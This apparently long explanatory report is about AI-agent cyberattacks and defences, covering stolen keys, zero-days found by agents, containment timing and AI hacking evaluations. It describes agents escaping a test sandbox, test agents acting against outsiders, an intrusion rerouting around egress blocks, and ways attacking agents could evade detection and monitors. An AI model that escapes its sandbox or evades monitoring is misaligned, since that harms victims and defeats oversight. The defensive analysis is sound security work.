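Many real keys are publicly exposed. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It also found that secrets leaked about twice as often in AI-assisted code as across GitHub generally. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

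Attackers' agents also take keys from running systems. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, agents running on ARTEX stole keys for AI services from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The pooled keys paid for the AI that searched for more. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* relays this account from Amazon, which learned of the campaign when the agents sent their working notes to Amazon's decoy servers.

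### What each control would have changed

| Control | FortiGate campaign | Key-store case |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Reused passwords alone would have failed | No effect, because a program logged in |
| Secret scanning and revocation | Little effect on the first login | Decisive, if the owner had cancelled the secret before the search |
| Short-lived credentials | Little effect, because people had chosen the passwords | An old leaked secret would have expired |
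| Managed identities | Little effect | The application would have had no secret to leak |
| Limits on reach | The firewalls would still have fallen, but with less to gain behind them | The login would have worked, perhaps without opening the key store |

Phishing-resistant login uses a pair of cryptographic keys that an employee's device creates when she registers. The device keeps the private key and gives the service the public one. At each login, the service sends a random number, the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting, and the service checks the signature with the public key. A password stolen from another site where she reused it is therefore not enough to log in, and the service rejects a signature obtained by a fake site because it contains the wrong address.

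The FortiGate attacker had only passwords, so even a weaker second factor, such as a code from a phone app, would very likely have kept him out. AWS first recommends an even simpler step, taking the management page off the open internet. Codes are less effective against phishing, because a fake site can ask for the code and pass it on to the real one within seconds. Microsoft's latest annual report recommends phishing-resistant second factors, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

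One way attackers get around login controls is to steal a session token, a string the service gives the browser after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Malicious software on the user's laptop can copy the token, and whoever has the copy is already logged in. Shorter sessions, and tokens that work only on the device that received them, reduce this risk.

Attackers can also strike when an employee sets up a login method. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes intruders who used passkeys, the most common form of phishing-resistant login, as a pretext for tricking people, then set up lasting access and read victims' files and email. Adding a new device or recovering an account therefore needs a check at least as strict as logging in with an existing device. Fastly, which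 sells protection for signup and password-reset pages, reports in *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that security chiefs brought together by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in November 2026 listed such pages, when exposed, among the ways in for AI agents.

Login controls can also fail because the login code is faulty. At WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers, a researcher's ARTEX agent got out of its test environment and breached an internal sales application. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the application's interface was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had meant only for developers' own machines. Better login for staff wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't need to impersonate an employee.

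GitHub automatically scans public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys, free of charge. The scan covers each repository's full history and the comments around the code. The best time to catch a key is before it is uploaded, and GitHub can also block an upload that contains a recognisable one.

Scanners for leaked secrets mostly look for known formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. They often miss a password that someone typed into an ordinary command. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public settings files from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. When a developer tells the agent not to ask again about a command, it saves the whole command, including any password in it. Two widely used scanners missed most of these secrets. An attacker's agent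 could probably recognise a password from the words around it, so it may find secrets that scanners miss.

A scanner's alert does nothing until someone revokes the secret, which means telling the service to stop accepting it. According to the headline of the GitGuardian employee's article, agents are faster than the teams that revoke secrets. The key-store case doesn't establish that, because the five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, and the secret may have been public for an hour or for years. Given how many secrets from 2022 still work, a company that revoked leaked keys within a day would probably disable most of the secrets an agent could find. It would still be too slow to stop an agent from using a key leaked that morning, unless it had automated the revocation.

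Companies delay replacing stolen keys because revoking a key breaks every program that uses it, and often nobody has a list of those programs. This happens even at very capable companies. In May 2026 attackers used stolen Microsoft secrets to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attackers seem to have reused them to compromise 73 of its repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. Replacing a key also doesn't remove any accounts, keys or permissions that an intruder added while the old key worked, so the security team has to look for those too.

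Short-lived credentials expire by themselves, so nobody has to remember to revoke them. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, sells a service that issues a token when a program needs one, restricts it to the task and lets it expire soon afterwards. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) contrasts this with keeping a permanent token in a vault, which makes the token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen.

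Expiry works very well against old leaks but does little against an attacker who steals a token soon after it is issued. The agent in Microsoft's case needed five minutes, so a token that lasts an hour would give an equally fast agent far more time than it needs. Replacing the underlying secret may not help straight away either, because tokens already issued can keep working until they expire.

A managed identity lets a cloud provider vouch for a program it is running. Harbeck's website would request a short-lived token from the cloud platform, which would issue it because the request came from the machine assigned to the website. The developers would never see a secret, so they couldn't publish one by accident. This would have prevented the leak in the key-store case if the application ran somewhere the platform supports. For other applications, Microsoft advises replacing secrets regularly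 and limiting how long they last.

An attacker who can run code on a machine that is allowed to request login tokens can request them too. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which had more than 190,000 downloads a month. The added code copied stored passwords and keys and requested new tokens from cloud services. Researchers at the security company StepSecurity confirmed that the code made these requests, but not that any service issued a token, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concluded that a machine able to request tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends building software on machines that exist for only one job, with credentials that expire within an hour and outbound connections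 only to approved addresses.

Limits on what each credential can reach are useful even when every other control has failed. Suppose the key of Harbeck's tracking website can only read the status of shipments. An agent that finds the key on GitHub can log in and learn where some parcels are, which does little harm. If the same key also opens the company's key store, the agent can take the credentials for everything else. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's incident responders saw attackers collect more credentials once inside in 52.2% of intrusions that began with a valid account.

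In the FortiGate campaign, the firewall's configuration file held the stolen credentials. AWS recommends checking whether staff use the same password for the VPN and their Windows accounts. In at least one organisation, the attacker had the main administrator's password in readable form, and Amazon's analysts couldn't tell whether it had been reused or was weak. A separate password and a second factor for administrators would have made access to the firewall much less useful to the attacker.

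An organisation can also restrict a program's key to certain network addresses. If Harbeck's database accepts the website's key only from the website's own server, a copy on an attacker's computer fails. This is one of the closest things programs have to a second factor, but someone has to update the list of addresses when servers move. The restriction would probably have stopped the agent in the key-store case at its first login.

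Companies have less control over what stolen credentials can reach when a supplier holds them. Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up its compromise of ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service companies, and the compromise let the group abuse application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). A customer can be exposed this way even if it replaces all its own keys on schedule. It can still limit what the supplier's application is allowed to do, but many companies approve these permissions at installation and never review them.

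A company can also plant a decoy credential, such as a fake key, where no legitimate user would look, so that any attempt to use it is a reliable alarm. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommends such traps against agents like these, and Microsoft has found that decoys reduce the attack traffic that reaches real systems. An agent that starts searching for secrets within 13 seconds should be fairly easy to lure. But if it tries a real key first, the alarm will come too late to warn of that login.

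## Can patching and exploit detection keep up with AI that finds software flaws?

An attacker who finds a flaw in Harbeck's tracking website may be able to bypass the login controls without a password or key. Patching still works against flaws that the software's makers know about, though organisations increasingly have only hours or days to install a fix. It doesn't protect against a flaw that an attacker's AI finds first, and in September 2026 attackers' agents found one in about 11 minutes. Against such a flaw, Harbeck depends on exploit detection that works without prior knowledge of the flaw, and on limits it has already placed on what an exploit can reach.

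### How exploit detection works

The simplest method compares network traffic or files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. After researchers publish a flaw, a security vendor studies what an exploit looks like on the network and writes a rule that blocks it. Customers often receive the rule before they have installed the patch. Signatures only work if somebody has already seen the flaw, and a small change to the attack can evade them. AI makes such changes easier to produce. According to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026), the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks told customers in October 2026 that its signature for a flaw in its own product matched known attacks, but that "variations may exist that cannot currently be detected". It recommended upgrading.

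A web application firewall checks each request before it reaches a website. Its general rules describe whole classes of attack, such as database commands typed into a form field, so they can stop an attack on an unreported flaw if the flaw belongs to a familiar class. Other rules can describe legitimate requests. If Harbeck's tracking page takes a ten-digit shipment number, the firewall can reject everything else. Writing these rules requires no knowledge of attacks, but someone has to write them for each page and update them whenever the site changes. General rules are easier to maintain, but they sometimes block customers, and operators then switch them off.

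Memory protections are built into operating systems and into compilers, which turn source code into programs. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name and copies in 200 characters without checking the length. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the program run their own code. To prevent this, the program can keep a random value next to the address and shut down if that value changes. The operating system can also refuse to run anything stored in areas meant for data, and load programs at unpredictable locations so that the attacker doesn't know where to jump. These protections work on flaws nobody has seen before, although skilled attackers can sometimes get around them by combining several flaws. They don't help when an attack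 leaves memory intact and gets the program to carry out a harmful request, such as saving a file in the wrong folder.

Behavioural alarms detect what an attacker does after an exploit. Harbeck's web server does not need to open a command line, add a program to the list that runs at startup or connect to an unknown address abroad. Endpoint detection can raise an alarm for any of these, whichever flaw the attacker used. By then the attacker already has a foothold, so the alarm helps only if the response is fast enough.

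Decoy servers can catch attacks on unknown flaws, just as decoy credentials catch intruders. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's remote-access products before anyone had disclosed it, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. Few companies could run a network like this, but Amazon turns what it learns into detection rules for its customers.

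### Two failures and a zero-day

On 10 September 2026 Amazon's analysts found a server open to anyone on the internet without a login. It ran Cairn, a free framework for attacking systems with AI agents, and contained the operator's prompts and the agents' output. AWS published its findings on 20 November as *Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own*. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and one goal, "obtain shell access", meaning control of a command line on the target. The agents worked out how to pursue it themselves over about 48 hours.

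At one university, the agents attacked Redis, a database that keeps its data in working memory. It accepted connections without a password, so it looked like an easy target. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on it and failed. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), they tried to escape from the restricted environment in which Redis runs scripts, write configuration files, corrupt the database's memory and make it load their own code. They also tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021, on another program on the same machine. A flaw in a neighbouring database let them map the internal network, but none of the passwords they tried on the services there worked.

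These failures most likely happened because the software was reasonably up to date. By default, recent versions of Redis don't let commands sent over the network load outside code or change where Redis writes its files. A program patched against Log4Shell is immune to that attack. If this explanation is right, patching and safe default settings protected the database from persistent agents even though it had no password.

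At another university, the agents targeted a server with GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, lab websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of username and password on the server's remote login, the campus portal, the VPN and other services. That is roughly 375 guesses per username, which might find a very common password but has no realistic chance of finding a long random one.

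The agents finally succeeded against a program that helps researchers label medical images. Its upload function used the filename supplied by the user to decide where to save the file. If a filename contains the symbols for "go up one folder", such a program can save the file outside the uploads folder. This mistake, called path traversal, has been familiar to programmers for decades. The agents mapped the program's functions, tested the filename field and were writing files wherever they wanted about 11 minutes after they began mapping.

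In a later session, the agents wrote a file that the programming language Python runs automatically whenever it starts. They then asked the application to begin a training job, which started Python and ran the file. The file opened a connection back to the attackers as root, the account with full control of the machine. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that a headline about root access in 11 minutes was therefore wrong. The human operator stepped in for one session, gave the agents a tunnel into a second university's network, where the same software was running, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts think the operator had used the same flaw to set up the tunnel.

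Reed notes that Amazon didn't name the program but infers that it was MONAI Label, an open-source tool whose maintainers credited AWS's disclosure account for reporting a matching flaw. The press has also treated it as MONAI Label, which is almost certainly correct. The attribution to China is weaker. Amazon has moderate confidence in it, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, timestamps in Chinese time and the choice of targets. Reed argues that language and clock settings are easy to fake, which leaves the targets as the best evidence.

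### Where the third attack could have failed

No patch existed, so the university would have needed other controls. MONAI Label's login is off by default. If the university had turned it on, or made the server reachable only from the lab's own network, the agents could not have used the upload function from the internet. A web application firewall with a general rule against path traversal might also have blocked the first test request, even though nobody knew of this flaw. But the agents spent 16 hours on one database, so they would probably have tried disguised versions of the request too.

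Other controls would still have worked after the agents discovered the flaw. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that MONAI Label's maintainers recommend running the server under an account without special privileges and restricting where it can write files. Limiting writes to the upload folder would have stopped the agents from planting the file that Python runs at startup. If they had got past that restriction, they would have gained only the account's limited rights. Reed suggests an alarm for new files in the places Python reads at startup. Letting the server contact only approved addresses would have blocked the connection back to the attackers.

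None of these controls is new or expensive, so the harder question is why they were missing. Reed asks whether central IT departments know about the tools that labs install for themselves. RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security centre at the University of Texas, describes another AI-run campaign, in which the targets' configuration protected them. It recommends requiring a login on every service that faces the internet and giving departments an easy way to register their own tools. If registering a server takes longer than setting one up, researchers will probably skip it. Taking such services off the internet altogether may be better, depending on how much the other layers can be trusted.

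Most successful attacks with Cairn also don't rely on zero-days. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. The largest group behind them had run over 1,100 attack projects, and roughly one task in ten reached its goal, according to Help Net Security. Another group, followed by Palo Alto Networks' researchers, breached 10 of the 25 organisations it attacked, mostly through weak passwords, login bypasses and old flaws. For most organisations, the standard advice about patches and passwords still covers most of what these agents exploit.

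### Why scanners miss a logic error

Criminals have also used AI to prepare a zero-day attack. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminal groups that had planned to attack a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Their script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication but still required a valid password, and stolen passwords are easy to get. A similar bypass would have given the FortiGate attacker, who had only passwords, a way past two-factor authentication, the control most likely to stop him.

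Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit. The script contained long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw. These features are stronger evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw, since a human could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. It was the first such case Google had identified, though CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* describes it as unlikely to be the first to occur.

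The flaw was a logic error. Google says only that a developer had hardcoded a trust assumption. As a hypothetical example, suppose Harbeck's website asks for a password and then a verification code, but skips the code if the request is labelled as internal, because the programmer assumed that only Harbeck's own systems would add that label. An attacker with a stolen password could then log in by adding the label to his request.

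Fuzzing and static analysis, two common kinds of automated testing, would probably miss this error. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes, which often indicate memory corruption. Harbeck's login code wouldn't crash, because it does exactly what the programmer wrote. Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for places where unchecked user input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, but the label never reaches one. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to understand that the code is meant to require a second factor from outsiders and notice that the exception defeats this purpose. Google thinks leading language models are good at this kind of reading, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

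The two flaws would also have tested exploit detection in different ways. These are estimates of how each method would have done:

| Method | Needs prior knowledge of the flaw? | Upload flaw in MONAI Label | Two-factor bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Yes | No use until the flaw became known | No use until the flaw became known |
| General web firewall rules | No, if the class is familiar | Might have blocked the strange filename | Little use, since the request looks ordinary |
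| Memory protections | No | No use | No use |
| Behavioural alarms | No | Good chance, from the new startup file and the root command line | Little use at login, better if the intruder then behaves oddly |

The planned attack apparently never succeeded. Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented it, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered it. The tool's maker has issued a patch. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass attacks, because extortion requires them to keep changing targets and the flaws rarely stay secret for long. Signatures can protect the later victims of such an attack, but the first victims need defences that don't depend on having seen the attack before.

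### The race between disclosure and patching

When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes this faster. AWS tested its own security testing agent on 37 recently disclosed flaws. For each flaw, the agent received a one-line hint and the web address of a running copy of the affected software. It exploited 33 of them. AWS sells the agent, so it has an interest in the result, but attackers are doing similar work. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

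Defenders were already losing time to patch before AI agents could find software flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its more recent averages are negative because attackers so often use a flaw before a patch exists. These averages cover only exploited flaws. Most flaws are never used in an attack, so a company doesn't have to fix everything within five days.

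In cases from the past year, the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attempts to exploit it has varied widely. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software, became public on 3 December 2025, and Amazon saw attempts to exploit it within hours. In October 2026, Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit another flaw, PHP2Shell, four days before disclosure. CJ Moses, who heads security at Amazon Integrated Security, notes that the flaw was still under embargo, so only the people preparing the fix should have known about it. Either the information leaked or someone found the flaw independently, which AI makes more likely.

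Many organisations remain unpatched long after attacks begin. Oracle fixed a serious flaw in its WebLogic server in January 2026, and attacks began as soon as exploit code appeared on 22 January. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only on 24 August, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Oracle WebLogic bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities*. A company that waited for the listing was exposed for seven months. The list is a poor signal to start patching because attacks are already under way when a flaw is added.

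Once a flaw is on the list, US federal agencies may get only three days to fix it. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* reports that the rule behind these deadlines gives priority to flaws on publicly exposed systems that would give an attacker total control. Ranking flaws by exposure makes sense, since a moderate flaw on a public website can be more urgent than a severe one on a machine outsiders cannot reach.

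Attackers also find exposed machines sooner. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the median time before someone first contacted a new Amazon decoy server fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, with the fastest contact after 87 seconds. Attempts to exploit known flaws in common AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Because these attempts were on decoys, they measure how hard attackers are looking but give little indication of how often they get in. Still, Harbeck can no longer assume that a test server put online for an afternoon will go unnoticed.

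Faster patching shortens exposure only after a fix is released. If Harbeck installs updates once a month, the average fix waits 15 days. Daily automatic updates would cut the wait to about half a day. For a flaw like React2Shell, which attackers began using within hours of disclosure, this removes about 97% of the exposure. It would have helped much less with the MONAI Label flaw. The agents were using that flaw by 10 September, but the maintainers published a warning only on 18 November and a fixed version on 22 November, 73 days after the attack. A university that updated monthly would have been exposed for about 88 days, and one that updated daily for about 74.

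The flaw was public for four days before a patch was available, so users had to rely on restrictions such as turning on the login or disconnecting the server. A new signature or firewall rule can provide similar temporary protection while a company tests a patch, so it helps to have the firewall in place beforehand.

Installing a patch doesn't always fix the flaw. In August 2026, attackers took over servers running N-able N-central through a flaw that an earlier patch had only partly fixed, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited N-able N-central Flaw to KEV After Customer Compromises* (2026). IT companies use N-central to manage their customers' computers, so the attackers could then move from the servers to those computers.

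A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. MONAI Label's maintainers tell users whose old servers were exposed to check those servers for suspicious file changes before putting them back into service. CISA requires federal agencies to check for signs of compromise in the most serious cases. An attacker with root access can delete the evidence on the machine, so Harbeck would need to keep copies of its logs elsewhere.

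### Defenders can search for flaws too

Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can test a program before anyone uses it, and a single fix protects every user who installs it. The agents found and exploited the path traversal flaw in MONAI Label in 11 minutes, so running a similar agent before release would very likely have caught it. Companies can test their own websites this way too. AWS contrasts its testing agent with ordinary scanners, which flag suspicious patterns in code but don't confirm that anyone could exploit them.

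AI has improved quickly at finding software flaws. In a 2025 test at UC Berkeley, AI models searched 188 open-source projects and found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days. That was only about 2% of all the flaws in the test, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. Google now uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them.

The largest known effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company gave selected software makers and security organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model before any general release, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them were still unpatched at the time, which is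 unsurprising because the programme had only just begun.

By late May, the maintainers of open-source projects had fixed about 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had found with an AI model and reported to them. The share fixed has presumably risen in the half year since, but the figures still illustrate the main difficulty, which is that AI can find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Someone has to confirm that each report is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers for all of this. The work can go quickly where there are enough staff. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by the same model.

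Attackers can also use AI to find flaws that have not been fixed yet. If their model is about as capable as the one that found a flaw, keeping the report confidential offers less protection than it used to, and maintainers have less time to prepare a fix in secret. This may have happened with PHP2Shell.

Even a quick fix protects only the systems that receive it. When researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw that let users run commands on GitHub's servers, GitHub patched it within six hours, according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter. The exploit made the software follow an unusual path, so GitHub could search its logs for that path and confirm that nobody else had used the flaw. The patch protected everyone using the GitHub website at once, but companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the update and check their logs themselves.

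## Can an AI-run intruder be caught before it does damage?

An AI-run intruder can sometimes be caught before it does damage, but seldom by a person who reads an alert and then investigates. In two intrusions that Microsoft described in late 2026, AI agents reached valuable data within five to seven minutes, and a well-run security team could easily take longer than that to cut off one machine. Defenders do better when software cuts off machines automatically or when the network slows the intruder down.

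### The containment race

To contain an attack, someone, or some program, has to notice it, decide that it is serious enough to act on, and then act, for example by disabling an account. Containment prevents a particular harm only if these delays add up to less than the time the intruder needs to cause it:

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(intruder)

T(intruder) starts at the intruder's first action and differs for each harm, so a team may be too late to stop the theft of a customer list but in time to stop the encryption of the file server.

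Many security teams aim to answer alerts within a fixed time. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, an opinion essay, compares a five-minute target with the five-minute key-store theft and concludes that the data may be gone before an analyst starts looking. The target also covers only part of the left side of the inequality, because it measures only the time between the alert and someone opening it. The table below favours the defenders by assuming that the alert appears the moment the intruder arrives.

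| Harm | Intruder's time | Time left after a five-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes data from a cloud key store | 5 minutes | None |
| Attackers query an internet provider's subscriber records | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Attackers gain footholds on three more of its servers | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Ransomware encrypts a company's files (one unverified account) | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |

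Suppose the analyst then takes ten minutes to establish that the alert is real and two more to isolate the machine. The total is 17 minutes, too late for every row. If an alarm instead goes off after two minutes and a rule isolates the machine within another minute, the total is three minutes, early enough for every row. Most of the time saved comes from automating the decision. According to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), CISA's December 2026 guidance calls for advance authorisation as well as faster containment. Such authorisation would presumably let staff disconnect a server without first finding a manager.

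### Seven minutes at an internet provider

On 1 December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a framework for AI-run attacks similar to ARTEX and Cairn. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they were querying the provider's subscriber records seven minutes after the first activity that Microsoft detected. The records held customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers, account identifiers, connection locations and equipment network identifiers. Within 13 minutes of that first activity, the attackers had also uploaded PHP shells to three neighbouring servers. These small scripts let an intruder run commands through a web server.

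Then a restriction on outbound traffic blocked direct connections from the provider's network to the outside. Within minutes, the attackers worked out what was blocking them and found another route through a relay inside the network. They took the data out through webhook and notification services, which programs normally use to send each other automatic messages.

The attackers used familiar techniques, such as reading passwords from configuration files, querying databases and changing scheduled tasks, but Microsoft found the tempo new. They changed accounts, tools and routes after each failure, and sometimes collected data while still spreading to other servers. A defender who expects an intrusion to proceed in order might see the spreading and assume that the theft has not begun. Microsoft advises treating the stages as overlapping until the logs show otherwise.

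Microsoft thinks CyberStrikeAI assisted with parts of the operation, but it found no proof that the operation was fully autonomous. It relies mostly on the rerouting, arguing that nobody could have scripted a response to an obstacle they didn't know about, so such a quick workaround strongly suggests AI. That is plausible but not conclusive, because blocked outbound connections are common and an experienced human intruder may well arrive with a relay ready. The evidence for a link to CyberStrikeAI is stronger, because the attackers communicated with a web address whose domain hosted one of the framework's control consoles.

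The operator has since replaced that console with a modified version of ARTEX, so a detection rule based on one framework's behaviour might have worked for only weeks. Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions, including at government bodies, retailers and a railway provider, but has not confirmed that they involved CyberStrikeAI or belonged to one campaign. ThreatBook, the security company that bought CyberStrikeAI in September, took the open-source version offline in late November, but this does not affect copies people had already downloaded.

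The blocked connection gave the provider a few more minutes and left a record of failures that could have triggered an alarm. A stricter rule that let the servers contact only a short list of approved destinations would probably have stopped the webhook route too, unless the provider's own software depended on the same services.

### Fourteen minutes, by one man's account

The evidence for a faster and more destructive attack is an account by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He described it on CNN while he was still helping the victim, an unnamed company. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports his account and notes that nobody has independently verified it.

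Kennedy said that more than 30 types of agent probed the company's systems at once. The attackers had valid usernames and passwords and found a flaw in how an application handled two-factor authentication. Within 14 minutes, they copied a substantial amount of data and then encrypted the whole file system. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, after its systems began producing errors and restarting.

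If those times are right, the company took roughly 270 minutes to detect a 14-minute attack. Detection ten times as fast would still have come 13 minutes after the attack ended. But encrypting an entire file system changes thousands of files in a burst, which endpoint detection products commonly look for. The company may have had no such software on the affected machines, or nobody may have been reading its alarms, so the speed of the agents may have been only part of the problem.

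### Are AI agents easy to notice?

The AI agents that attackers use today generate a lot of detectable activity. Microsoft found that the intruders at the internet provider left extensive traces of their behaviour because they adapted quickly and often duplicated their own work. Storm-0940's password-spraying run was even more conspicuous. It targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations, with an average of more than 460 failed logins per account, and Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. The group's successful break-ins used other methods.

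An intruder's unusual activity helps defenders only if they have systems that can detect it. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of AI models against a copy of AISI's own research platform, protected by the same detection systems as the original. An agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access chained five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in model use. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, with a sensor on each machine, flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. In the same month, July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, which led it to discover that agents in a separate test were acting against outsiders, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

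Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to become harder to detect. An agent can write new code for each target to evade signatures, vary its tactics, stay below alarm thresholds, and blend in with the legitimate AI agents a company runs. If attackers spread the steps over several models and vendors, no single provider sees enough to recognise the attack. The researchers also expect agents to sort stolen information inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable part, which would make alarms for large transfers less effective.

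These two views conflict less than they seem to, because much of the noise agents now make probably depends on how operators run them. Telling an agent to try one password per account per day would make the attack quieter, but it would also increase T(intruder) and give defenders more time. The quiet approach still suits AI well, because a human intruder who waits three weeks between steps uses up expensive time, whereas software can wait in a thousand networks at once for very little money. Varying an agent's code also helps it evade signatures more than it hides its behaviour, since an agent stealing Harbeck's customer database still has to connect to it and move data out.

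Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose detection-in-depth, which applies layered defences to detecting attacks. Legitimate agents would carry cryptographic identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure such as power and water companies. Defenders would use decoys and AI analysis of alerts to look for intruders inside each network, and companies and governments would share their signals internationally. An attacker's agent has no reason to carry an honest identifier, so the identifiers would mainly help defenders set known agents aside and look harder at the rest. The researchers argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. They also concede that very little is known about how attacking agents behave, so the proposal is more a research programme than a tested defence.

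### What the simulated intrusions measured

In April 2026, two AI models completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With only ten attempts each, the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. A newer version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

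These networks had no defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so T(detect) was in effect infinite. Mythos could fail seven times without consequence, whereas a failed attempt on a real network may give the intruder away. AISI concluded that the test could not settle whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and announced that it would build ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and live incident response. By late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no results from such a range.

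Other studies have tested agents against some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, some of which had decoys or host defences. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading from a foothold, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. The agents triggered decoys and left warning signs, but also altered their attack code to get past the host defences. The consultancy Booz Allen scored models partly on how far they got through a defended network, using network logs instead of the models' own claims. Claude Mythos scored 80, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Half of that measure concerned finding flaws in compiled software, so the score gives little idea of how often defenders would have caught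 the model.

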